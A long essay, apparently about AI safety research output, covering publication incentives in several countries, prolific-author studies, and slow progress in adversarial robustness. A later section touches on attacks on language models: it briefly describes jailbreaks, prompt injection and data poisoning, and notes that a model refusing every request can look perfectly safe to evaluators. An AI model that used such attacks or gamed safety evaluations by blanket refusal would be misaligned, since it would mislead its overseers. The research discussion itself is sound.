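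The newcomer asked whether it wasn't awkward to agree that the field had a problem while building a business on that problem. Algoverse has a commercial reason to get as many teams published as possible, because acceptances help it attract students. Zhu says he would like workshops to have a higher standard, but that would make the course harder to sell.

### Authorship, slicing and who pays

Most of Zhu's total appears to come from joining many teams. The 60 papers announced in October had almost four student authors each on average. If a typical paper had four students and one mentor, fractional counting, which gives each author an equal share of a paper, would reduce Zhu's 113 papers to about 23. That is still a lot for one year, and Farid would surely dispute that Zhu deserves an equal share of every paper.

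Some critics would limit how many papers one person can publish. *Prolific authors and why they’re a problem* (2026) suggests that a large publisher of computing research could allow each author perhaps 24 papers a year, so that people would have to choose the ones they had really worked on. The post concedes that they might instead choose the papers they expected to have the most impact. A limit might take Zhu's name off most of his papers, but students could still publish them, and readers and reviewers would have just as much to read.

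The October list shows little sign that teams split projects into several papers. If they had, the same groups of students should appear on several papers, but only one pair of different papers has exactly the same student authors. Both papers concern bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and someone would have to read them to decide whether they belong together. Nearly all the other papers come from different groups, as one would expect from many small projects run by one company. Some may well be thin, but that is a separate problem from splitting.

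Algoverse's students, whose families pay for the course, mostly hope to impress universities and employers. The company says on its website that two of the four people who wrote a NeurIPS workshop paper later got into Stanford, and it quotes a former student who believes the research helped him get into Berkeley. Nothing in the case shows that anyone used these papers to win money from an AI safety funder.

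It is unclear who funds the free fellowship. The roadmap's author says it is Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, while Zhu mentioned only "philanthropic organizations". The newcomer searched the funder's website and Google for a record of the grant and found nothing. If Coefficient Giving does fund the fellowship, it could usefully publish its reasons for the grant, including whether it considered the paid programme's publication totals or read any of the papers.

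## What other sciences show about paying for papers and about prolific authors

There is no public record of an AI safety funder paying by the paper, but governments have paid universities that way, and researchers have measured how output changed. Other researchers have asked whether the people who publish most also do the best work. If they do, a funder with no time to read the papers could still learn something by counting them.

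### A price for every paper

In the 1990s, Australia divided part of its research money among universities by formula. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and publications entered the formula in 1995. An article in *Nature* earned a university the same amount as one in a little-read journal. Linda Butler of the Australian National University calculated in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that a standard unit, such as a journal article, was worth 761 Australian dollars to a university in 1996, 1,089 in 2000 and 3,307 in 2002. A book eventually counted for five units.

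Australian universities published 37,721 papers in the main citation indexes in 1988–1992 and 60,014 in 1996–2000, a rise of 59%. Butler sorted science journals into four groups by how often other researchers cited their papers, then tracked the universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
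| Most cited | −2% | +28% |
| Second group | −8% | +15% |
| Third group | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited | −4% | +100% |

The universities gained ground in every group, including the best journals, but their share of the least-cited journals doubled.

Butler tested other explanations for the rise. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or CSIRO, the national research organisation, and their output showed no similar change. The universities' output rose in every field, usually most steeply in the least-cited journals. This is good evidence that the formula, or the expectation of it, led universities to publish more.

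It doesn't show what individual researchers did differently. *Science of science* (2022) argues that such a causal claim needs a convincing link from the national policy to individuals and back to the national figures. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* supplies part of that link. It reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

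Those individuals could have split their projects, written up results they would once have left unpublished, or moved to different journals. Government auditors accepted any journal in the main citation indexes as peer reviewed, but universities had to prove that any other journal was. An author who switched from an unindexed journal to an indexed one would therefore have raised Butler's count without writing an extra paper.

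### Did Australian research get worse?

Australia became a standard warning about paying for papers because Butler reported, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, that the country's share of the world's indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade while its citation impact had fallen behind. Australia ranked sixth of 11 OECD countries on citation impact in 1988 and tenth by 1993. She concluded that the main cause of the increased share was a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on publication counts and hardly anyone considered quality.

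Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of output and the quality of its research had both risen. They argued that paying for output, if it affected quality at all, improved it.

The disagreement is partly about when the policy began to matter. The fall to tenth place was complete two years before publication counts entered the formula, so the payments themselves can't have caused it. Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and were responding before they took effect, as Purnell (2019) reports in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. That is plausible for 1992 or 1993, but less so for 1988, when the slide began. A longer series avoids this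 problem but also covers other changes. From 2001, for example, formulas distributed nearly three times as much money as before, so later results reflect a different policy.

The choice of comparison matters too. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, explain that Butler divided a country's share of the world's citations by its share of the world's papers. Suppose a country goes from 2.0% of both to 2.5% of papers and 2.3% of citations. Its score falls from 1 to 0.92, even though its share of citations has grown. A government would welcome this change if it cared about total influence, but not if it cared about the average paper. Australia could also drop several places in a ranking of countries while its own papers improved, if other countries improved faster.

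This can't be the whole explanation, because van den Besselaar and colleagues also found a rise in average impact per paper. They measured how often people cited each article, whereas Butler's four groups are based on the average for the journal. Her method therefore counts a well-cited paper in a low-impact journal as weak, while theirs counts it as strong. Purnell reports that Butler herself objected to treating a paper in a low-impact journal as low-quality research.

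A short citation window can also create an apparent decline. When Butler sorted journals, she counted only citations made in the same five years the papers came out. Suppose each paper gets one citation in every year after it appears. With steady output, the average over five years is 2.0 citations per paper. If output grows by 6% a year, roughly the Australian universities' rate in the 1990s, the average is 1.88, because more of the papers are new. A country comparison with the same window would make a country growing this fast look about 6% worse, although growth elsewhere would cancel some of the difference.

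Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two Australian claims and asked how both could come from competent researchers. According to Gareev and Peker, he thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. It is well established that output rose, but not that quality suffered.

In a more recent ranking for economics and business, Australia was joint fourth in the world by number of papers and nineteenth by citations per paper, according to *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017). This fits Butler's account but can't settle the dispute, because without an earlier ranking for comparison, we can't tell whether the funding formula contributed to the result.

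Gareev and Peker looked for a middle position in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. A larger share of papers in the most prestigious journals was associated with fewer papers per researcher, as Butler would expect. Higher citation rates were associated with more papers per researcher, though this association weakened as citation rates rose, which is closer to what van den Besselaar and colleagues found. Even within one data set, the apparent trade-off between quantity and quality depends on whether quality is measured by journal prestige or by citations. Regional totals can't show whether individual researchers wrote better or worse papers after publishing more.

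### Paying more for better venues

In 2005 Norway introduced a publication formula designed with the Australian experience in mind. According to Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, the formula gives more points for publishing with a selected group of leading journals and publishers, which together produce about a fifth of the world's papers in each field. It also uses fractional counting.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) reported in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* that Norwegian output rose without the shift to weaker journals that Butler had found in Australia. Schneider called the gain in citations "meagre". A published reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argued that the comparison's own evidence contradicted its conclusion that Norway's model had worked better. If the quality of Australian research never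 fell, Norway's design can't be credited with preventing a similar fall.

Fractional counting does not remove the incentive to slice papers. Two researchers who split one paper into three still earn three times the points if all three appear in journals of the same rank. Paying more for papers in leading journals can remove that gain. If one paper there is worth three elsewhere, a team whose whole project could get into a leading journal has no reason to split it into three lesser papers, though a team with no hope of getting in still has one.

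Denmark copied the Norwegian model without adopting any particular goals for how its researchers should publish. Some of those involved said it would probably "cause the least damage". The Technical University of Denmark complained that the model rewarded quantity and said the government should pay for citations instead. Schneider compared the two approaches in science and technology and found that the university would gain more from citations, but that it already gained more from publication points than any other Danish university. He argued that citation rewards are harder to influence but would probably favour institutions that were already ahead.

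Indonesia shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't distinguish between kinds of paper. From 2012, its guidelines encouraged academics to publish in international databases but gave conference papers the same standing as journal articles. Purnell found that the share of Indonesian papers published at conferences then rose far above the global norm, a rise not seen in any other South East Asian country. The conferences Indonesian authors used most were also increasingly held in Indonesia.

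Purnell thinks the most likely explanation is that conference papers were quicker and easier to publish and counted just as much towards promotion. He looked at the proportion of conference papers instead of their number, and checked it in several databases in case one of them had simply begun to include more conferences. But the design can't rule out other causes. For example, the government also offered money for travel to overseas conferences, which would produce more conference papers whatever the promotion rules were.

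### Bonuses and caps

Some countries reward researchers directly. Since 1989, Spain has paid salary bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals in each subject. Butler notes that Spanish output in the main citation indexes rose well above its long-term trend. She considered the policy a success on its own terms because its aim was more international papers, but thought Australia's formula a failure because the government there had meant to reward quality.

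In 2011, the economists Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan compared national incentives with submissions to the journal *Science* during the 2000s. Countries that introduced cash bonuses for individuals submitted more papers, but the journal didn't accept correspondingly more. Career rewards, such as promotion, were associated with more published papers. Most of the extra submissions under the cash schemes seem to have had little chance of acceptance. Each took little effort to submit, but *Science* still had to assess it.

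These comparisons don't prove that the bonuses caused the change, since a government that starts paying for papers is probably changing other parts of its research policy too. They also concern one of the most selective journals in the world, while someone who wants a longer list of preprints doesn't have to get through that kind of selection.

Another approach is to limit how much work evaluators consider, as Britain's national research assessment does. In its 2021 round, the Research Excellence Framework, each department submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, with at least one and no more than five from any individual. Expert panels judged their quality. A researcher would therefore gain nothing by splitting a strong paper to produce a sixth output, and might lower the score of the other five. Nor could a department submit more outputs by splitting papers, because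 the number it submitted depended on the size of its staff.

Caps can still affect what people publish. Journal articles made up 57% of what universities submitted to the 2001 British exercise and 77% in 2014, according to research that Purnell cites. This rise doesn't by itself show that people stopped writing books, because universities choose what to submit and may have favoured articles if they expected panels to rate them highly.

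*Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) reports that the VTR, an Italian research assessment, covered less than 10% of each university's output. At that level, assessors would never see most extra papers. But Italy had not yet linked the results to funding, so the VTR can't show how researchers behave when money depends on a small sample of output.

### Do prolific researchers write the best papers?

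According to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's equal-odds rule for creative careers, each of a person's works has about the same chance of becoming a hit, so people who produce more works have more hits. If the odds are similar across researchers, a funder can learn something from a list of papers without reading them.

Suppose every paper has a 3% chance of becoming a hit. A researcher with 10 papers can expect 0.3 hits and has a 26% chance of at least one, while a researcher with 30 papers can expect 0.9 and has a 60% chance. The number of papers therefore helps predict whether a researcher will have a hit, but it is far from guaranteeing one.

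If the researcher with 10 projects splits each one into three papers, and the split doesn't change the project's overall chance of success, that chance is shared among the three papers.

| Researcher | Projects | Papers | Chance that each paper becomes a hit | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper per project | 10 | 10 | 3% | 0.3 |
| One paper per project | 30 | 30 | 3% | 0.9 |
| Three papers per project | 10 | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |

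The last two researchers have the same number of papers, but one can expect three times as many hits as the other. A funder who relied on the equal-odds rule would overestimate the lower figure by a factor of three.

Splitting distorts the funder's ranking of people when some split more than others. If everybody split every project into three, the funder would overestimate everyone but could still rank them correctly. Those who most need a longer list of papers have the strongest reason to split, and they are often the newcomers the funder knows least about. Once people know that the funder counts papers, the chance of success per paper is also likely to fall because they will write up weaker results and choose safer questions.

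Large studies of prolific authors mostly support the view that quantity and quality go together. In 2016, Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar examined the papers that about 48,000 Swedish researchers published from 2008 to 2011, with citations counted up to 2014. Researchers who published more also produced more of the highly cited papers. Both men later worked on the Australian reanalysis, so the two results are less independent than results from separate teams would be.

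Vincent Larivière and Rodrigo Costas, also in 2016, used records from 1980 to 2013 for about 28 million authors to measure the proportion of each author's papers that were among the top 1% by citations. This is a harder test than counting hits. If the equal-odds rule held exactly, the proportion would be the same for authors with many papers and authors with few. On average it rose with the number of papers, so the most prolific authors did better than the rule predicts. The pattern was weaker among younger cohorts, where extra papers sometimes brought diminishing returns.

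That exception matters because fellowships and junior jobs go mostly to younger people. Younger researchers may have written more marginal papers because they entered a system that already rewarded publication counts. But they had also had less time to build a reputation and collect citations, so the study can't show that incentives caused the difference.

Neither study shows that a particular researcher would do better work by writing more papers. A talented person with good students and plenty of money will tend to publish often and have more high-impact papers. The head of a large laboratory may co-author all its papers, and will look both prolific and brilliant if given full credit for each one. Gareev and Peker, citing Larivière and Costas among others, note that field, age, gender, experience and institution all affect the relationship between output and impact.

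Citations also have problems as a test of quality. Gareev and Peker point out that authors with many papers have more opportunities to cite themselves, and that earlier research suggests rewarding citations may encourage self-citation.

### A good strategy for one researcher can be bad for a field

Even if prolific researchers write better papers, their field could suffer if everyone published as much, because readers have limited time. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this idea in 2021 on about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In years when a field published very many papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed more slowly, and a new paper had less chance of ever joining it.

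Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers. A new idea that isn't noticed quickly may then never be noticed, because hundreds of others will appear before people have had time to think about it. This would happen even if all the new papers were good. Splitting papers makes the problem slightly worse by spreading the same ideas over more titles.

Large fields may keep citing the same papers for less worrying reasons. These fields are often mature, and the papers may have got the basics right. Researchers also cite standard methods out of habit, even when their thinking has moved on. Chu and Evans measured citations, which are only indirect evidence of whether a field has learned anything.

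Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in 2025 that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seemed to have stayed constant or slowed. They called this the "production-progress paradox" and offered several kinds of evidence for it.

One study looked at "disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without also citing the work those papers were based on. It found that such papers have become a smaller share of all papers. But changes in how people cite could produce the same trend, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The measure also gives a low score to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures.

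Researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s judged the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though science had grown enormously. But the committees can honour only a few discoveries a year, so this comparison misses any increase in the number that fell just short of a prize. The proportion of prizewinning work less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. This may be because discoveries have become rarer or because the committees have a longer backlog of old ones to honour.

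Economists have found that the same improvement in computer chips, crop yields or life expectancy now takes more researchers than it used to. This is probably the most direct evidence, because it doesn't depend on citations or prizes. It shows that progress per researcher has fallen, which doesn't mean that total progress has. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the decline relative to effort is much clearer than any decline in total progress.

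Narayanan and Kapoor blame the decline in the rate of progress partly on overproduction, since researchers under constant pressure to publish avoid risky questions. Biomedical researchers, for example, have increasingly studied molecules that others already consider important. Another explanation is that scientists have already made the easiest discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is at most part of the answer, because new fields keep supplying fresh problems. The difference matters to a funder, because if problems have become harder, asking for fewer papers won't bring back the old rate of progress.

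### How much applies to AI safety

The strongest lesson from other countries is that people respond to the rules about which papers count, and even modest payments to institutions may be enough to cause this. The rewards in AI safety are less formal but can be much larger for the individual. An Australian university earned 761 dollars for an article in 1996, whereas a paper might help a fellow get a full-time job. But no formula forces an AI safety funder to pay for a paper it considers worthless, and a small foundation can change its approach faster than a national government.

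Indonesia's experience may be the most relevant. If a programme counts "publications" without defining what qualifies, people have a reason to choose whatever is quickest to publish, which in AI safety means preprints, workshop papers and forum posts. The details don't transfer directly, because main-track conference papers in computer science often go through harder review than journal articles do. A programme could follow Norway and give more credit for main-track papers, but this would penalise useful work that suits a workshop or has to come out quickly. The weighting is therefore better used to check a publication total than to decide who gets funding.

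The studies of prolific authors carry over less well, because they mostly compare people with enough papers for a pattern to appear. In most MATS cohorts, the median fellow had two publications or fewer. At a 3% hit rate, a fellow with three papers can expect 0.09 hits and a fellow with one can expect 0.03, so the expected difference would reach one hit with about 17 fellows of each kind. A reviewer who ranks two applicants by the difference between one paper and three is therefore using almost no information, even if neither has split one paper into several.

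Chu and Evans studied fields far larger than AI safety, the largest of which publish tens of thousands of papers a year. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 main-track safety papers in 2025, but safety researchers also read general machine learning, and the same ten conferences accepted more than 20,000 papers on all topics that year. A young field's most-cited papers may also change rapidly simply because it has no old ones, so fast turnover wouldn't prove that its readers are coping with the number of papers.

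An AI safety funder that decides to give papers more weight could avoid some of the Australian confusion by announcing the date of the change in advance and choosing its citation window and comparison group before it sees any results. It could then follow both its own grantees and people funded by others, much as Butler compared universities with hospitals. Experts would still have to read a sample of papers from both groups to check for slicing.

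## Whether subfields of AI safety with more papers have solved more of their problems

A subfield's papers can keep gaining citations while its main problem stays unsolved. To see whether more papers have come with more progress, we need a problem that has stayed the same for years and a measure of success that doesn't depend on the number of papers. Adversarial robustness, the study of how well AI systems perform when someone alters their input to make them fail, is one of the few parts of AI safety that have both.

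In the standard version of the problem, someone alters a picture of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat, but an image classifier labels it a dog. Researchers often test defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack.

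*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public scoreboard of defences against altered pictures. It lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% of altered ones. A team can't raise its score by splitting the paper about its defence into three, so the scoreboard offers a way to check progress that split papers don't distort.

### Thousands of papers and eight points

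Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list of all the papers on these attacks and defences. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019, when he last updated his reading guide for newcomers (Carlini 2018). Carlini's version ended in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda continues the list using software trained on his choices, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers, covering less than a year.

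| Year | Best robust accuracy published that year | Papers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Over 1,000 (November) |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Over 2,000 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | |
| 2022 | 65.79% | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | |
| 2024 | 73.71% | |
| 2025 | No new entry | 13,697 (September) |
| 2026 | No new entry | About 16,500 (September) |

The scores come from a May 2026 copy of the scoreboard's data, except the 2018 score, which comes from an older copy. The 2020 paper count is an estimate RobustBench gave at the time.

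The best score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020. Researchers wrote more than 10,000 further papers by September 2025, but the best score rose by less than 8 points over that time. Gains per paper fell, but this happens on most problems once people have found the easy improvements, so it doesn't show that the later papers were worthless.

The top score may also be closer to the limit than it looks. According to earlier research summarised in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people too. If 90% is the limit, the best defence was 46 points short of it in 2018 and 16 points short in 2024, so researchers have closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. Carlini, who is often critical of the field, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that accuracy under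 attack is usually 50% or 60%, perhaps 70%, and that this is good compared with zero.

The paper totals cover much more than CIFAR-10. The additions from August 2026 include work on malware detectors, robots and language-model agents. Many papers on the list present attacks, which can't raise a defence's score, and others study theory or different kinds of data. The table therefore compares the number of papers on a broad subject with progress on its best-known test.

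It is unclear why the record has stood since 2024. The copy of the data may be out of date, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also found no model later than 2024 among the scoreboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries. Perhaps nobody has done better, or researchers have moved on to language models and stopped submitting.

### Bigger models and more pictures

Part of the gain came from scale. The 2018 record holder, WideResNet-34-10, was a medium-sized network trained only on the images in CIFAR-10. The best model of 2023 was larger and was also trained on 50 million computer-generated images.

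Comparing only models that had the 2018 design and used no added pictures removes most of this effect. The best of these scored 44.0% in 2018, 53.1% in 2019, 56.2% in 2020 and 58.0% in 2022. The scoreboard's later entries of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, scored 57.1% and 57.3%. With the network and data held fixed, the best score has risen by less than two points since 2020.

That comparison is harsh, since learning how to use more data is a real discovery. But it shows that a safety score can improve because of advances elsewhere. One of the leading entries from 2023 comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and diffusion models are image generators that people mostly build for other purposes. A funder who attributed the whole rise to robustness papers would be giving them too much credit.

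Many papers were not attempts to set a new top score. The May 2026 data include 70 defended CIFAR-10 models from 2020 or later, and 36 of them score below the best model of 2019. Some of the researchers who built them wanted faster training, and others wanted a smaller network or a new design. Such work can be useful to someone with little computing power, but the top score doesn't reflect it.

The data also provide a little evidence about slicing. The 75 defended models come from 45 works, several of which present three, four or five models each. These teams could have written up some of their models separately, but didn't. They are not typical, though, because they got their models onto a selective scoreboard, and the works make up a tiny fraction of Carlini's list.

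### The cost of a higher score

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than standard classifiers do. Papers on new defences rarely report how many more, so Bunzel calculated it for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards.

| Test | Robust models | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average robust accuracy | Accuracy lost against an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
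|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard attack limit | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, a weaker kind of attack | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used the figure for a related design instead. Using only exact matches narrows the range of average losses from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0.

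Robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures than they used to. The most robust model of 2018 got 87.14% of these pictures right, while the 2024 leader got 93.68% and is also more robust. It is still almost six points behind the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5%. The averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are also a reason not to judge the subfield by its easiest dataset.

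A model that resists deliberate changes may be worse at handling accidental ones. Croce and colleagues show this with 1,000 pictures obscured by heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% of them right, while three robust classifiers got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that robust training helps on average across many types of damage, but anyone who knew only the headline score would not expect the result with fog.

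### Defences that didn't last

Published defences are often weaker than their makers believed. The scoreboard uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and *RobustBench* reports in its abstract that a large study with these attacks improved on almost all the original evaluations, which means that nearly every defence in the study was less robust than its paper had claimed.

A 2024 copy of the scoreboard that Carlini posted lists four defences with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Two of them came from papers at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

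Even the standard test, AutoAttack, can overstate how robust a defence is. One defence from NeurIPS 2021 scored 71.28% on it, which would have been a record by nearly five points. Testers then used an attack chosen for that defence, and the score fell to 64.20%. Without that second test, the table above would show a jump in 2021 and then no improvement until 2024. A similar correction may explain why Bunzel gives 75.28% for a 2024 model that is listed at 73.10% in the scoreboard's data.

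In *Are adversarial example defenses improving* (2020), Carlini called the rate at which top conferences accepted broken defences "concerning". He noted that many more defences with obvious flaws appeared on arXiv and never passed peer review. Those preprints still count in any total based on arXiv. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) described the same cycle, in which researchers propose a defence against known attacks, others break it, and someone proposes another.

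This cycle can produce many papers even if nobody splits a result across several of them. Suppose one team publishes a defence, a second team breaks it, and the first team publishes a repaired version that a third team breaks. Each of the four papers has a separate finding, but the best robust accuracy hasn't improved. The two papers that broke the defences were still worth writing, because they stopped people from relying on something that didn't work. A funder who counted papers would credit all four equally, and one who looked only at the best robust accuracy would see no progress.

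Refuted ideas can also save other researchers time. The RobustBench team now rejects some kinds of defence that had repeatedly looked strong only because they made testing harder. It could write those rules because earlier papers had proposed such defences and others had shown their flaws. Learning this from 20 failures instead of several hundred would have taken less work, and repeating a known mistake teaches the field very little.

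### Language models make success harder to define

The subfield has since turned to language models, and several of the people who know it best think its prospects have got worse. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which appeared at ICML 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the old image problem "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of papers may bring no meaningful progress.

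| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which people may disagree about |
| What the attacker may do | Change each colour value by a small, fixed amount | Write anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| How researchers keep score | Accuracy on a fixed set of pictures | Often by asking another language model to judge the answers |
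| What they test | A model that others can download | Often a commercial system that changes without notice |

Many language models used as judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, and there is no agreed way to do that for a general-purpose system.

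Carlini wrote this assessment with three others, so it isn't independent of his earlier criticism. But the RobustBench scores come from a different team, and they support the claim that progress on the image problem has been slow.

Rando and colleagues mark which of seven difficulties affect each of six research areas. Poisoning (tampering with training data) has all seven. Jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) each have six. Models meant to stay safe after someone retrains them have five. Membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in the training data) has three.

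They don't count the papers in each area, so these marks can't show whether areas with more papers have done better. But much of the recent growth that Silva and Oduro found was in work on attacking, defending and constraining models. If Rando and colleagues are right, that is the kind of research where it is hardest to tell whether a paper has achieved anything.

Research on unlearning solved its original problem and moved on to one that remains unsolved. Researchers first asked how to make a model behave as though it had never seen one particular training example, and they found exact solutions. Now they want to remove a whole topic, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, without damaging the model's grasp of ordinary biology. Nobody can say precisely which training texts such knowledge came from, and a model that won't produce the information may still contain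 it. Both problems are called unlearning, so a historian of the subfield could fairly report success on the first or a lack of success on the second.

### How much of this pessimism is justified

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own view, including that the problems look harder because researchers now work on more realistic ones. Attackers outside a laboratory, for example, don't have to limit their changes to eight steps of colour per pixel. This is a fair defence of studying different problems, but it gives no reason to believe that the new research is succeeding.

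Some researchers think preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting image classifiers. A classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to withhold certain information, such as instructions for making explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that people can ask for the same information in many ways, including through a series of innocent-looking questions. This makes it hard even to test whether a model will never reveal it.

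Companies also combine several safeguards, so that if an attacker gets past one, another may stop them. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly and that secrecy may hide weaknesses until somebody exploits them.

The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues say this may well be true of typical attacks, but they don't think the worst case has improved much, because most models still produce harmful answers for a sufficiently determined attacker. Whether the typical case or the worst case matters more depends on how much harm one answer can do. Cutting the number of failures by 90% removes most of the problem if each bad answer causes minor harm, but it helps much less if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, because an attacker needs to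 succeed only once.

They recommend that each paper state whether it studies a real security weakness or tries to improve scientific understanding. For the second purpose, they favour small, precisely defined problems. This supports some of the narrow papers that people in AI safety complain about, because a well-defined question lets later researchers measure whether they have done better, while an ambitious paper on a vague question may contain no result that others can check.

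Carlini has given this warning directly to alignment researchers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said he was one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment, and he offered his own field as a "cautionary tale" of what theirs might look like in ten years. The two fields differ, and alignment researchers have the advantage of seeing what went wrong in adversarial machine learning.

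### Why crowded subfields can look unsuccessful

Robustness has an enormous number of papers, and its central problem is still unsolved. This does not show that the papers held it back, because researchers keep writing papers about unsolved problems. If one subfield solves its problem after 50 papers, researchers will leave it, while another may still be stuck after 5,000 and gain hundreds more each year. The subfield with more papers would then have had less success, even if every paper in both had helped.

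Ordinary classification on CIFAR-10 is nearly solved. The best model already scored 99.37% in 2019. The robust version uses the same pictures and the same kinds of network, so the difference in results must come mostly from the presence of an opponent.

In his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared six years of work on adversarial examples with three years of work on generating images. He found the adversarial work less impressive and asked whether the field had made any progress at all. The comparison illustrates the slow progress, but people who build image generators don't have rivals searching for any image their system gets wrong.

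Funders sometimes also use the amount of existing research to judge where extra money would do the most good. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 post from FAR.AI, observed that robustness had received a lot of attention "but with only modest progress". The post therefore favoured research into alignment methods that would still work if AI systems stayed vulnerable, since far fewer people were studying them. This is a more sensible use of volume than treating it as a sign of success, but an area may have few papers simply because nobody can think of anything promising to try.

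A proper comparison would need many subfields, chosen before anyone looked at the results. Experts could start by listing the ten questions they most wanted answered in each subfield. Five years later, other experts who hadn't seen the paper counts would judge which questions had good answers. Subfields would still differ in difficulty, but the first group could also estimate how hard each question was.

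Even this comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. With only ten subfields, the correlation between papers and answered questions would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. AI safety may not have many more than ten subfields distinct enough to compare. It would probably be more informative to track each subfield over time, as the robustness scoreboard does, and to ask experts which papers made the difference.

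### Better documentation as output grew

Progress on the central problem is a high standard. A lower one is that papers don't get sloppier as researchers write more of them, and across AI research as a whole, papers seem to have become easier to check. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, which together published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

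Coakley and colleagues used a language model to look in papers for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including the code, data and settings. They tested the method on papers that people had already labelled, and checked another 160 by hand. About 92% of the papers reported experiments, and the percentages below refer only to those.

| What the papers provided | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
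| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open data | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

This is good evidence that fast growth doesn't have to lower standards, but it doesn't show that growth raised them. Coakley and colleagues attribute the improvement to a general movement towards open science, which happened over the same years.

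Conferences also introduced checklists on which authors report what they have documented, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. The checklist made no visible difference to the share of NeurIPS papers with open code, which had been rising by 5.0 percentage points a year and then rose by 4.9. The share describing their hardware had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7. Authors probably responded more readily to the hardware item because describing hardware takes one sentence, while preparing code for strangers can take days.

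The same study estimates that 28% of experimental papers were reproducible in 2014 and 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues calculated these figures without testing the papers, by applying an earlier project's success rates to every year. That project reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data and 5 of 15 that shared only data. With samples that small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97% for the first group and from 15% to 58% for the second.

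The estimate also counts no results as right from papers that used private data, although some may well be. Among only the papers with open data, the same calculation gives about 42% in 2014 and 70% in 2024. The improvement is still large, but less of it comes from missing information.

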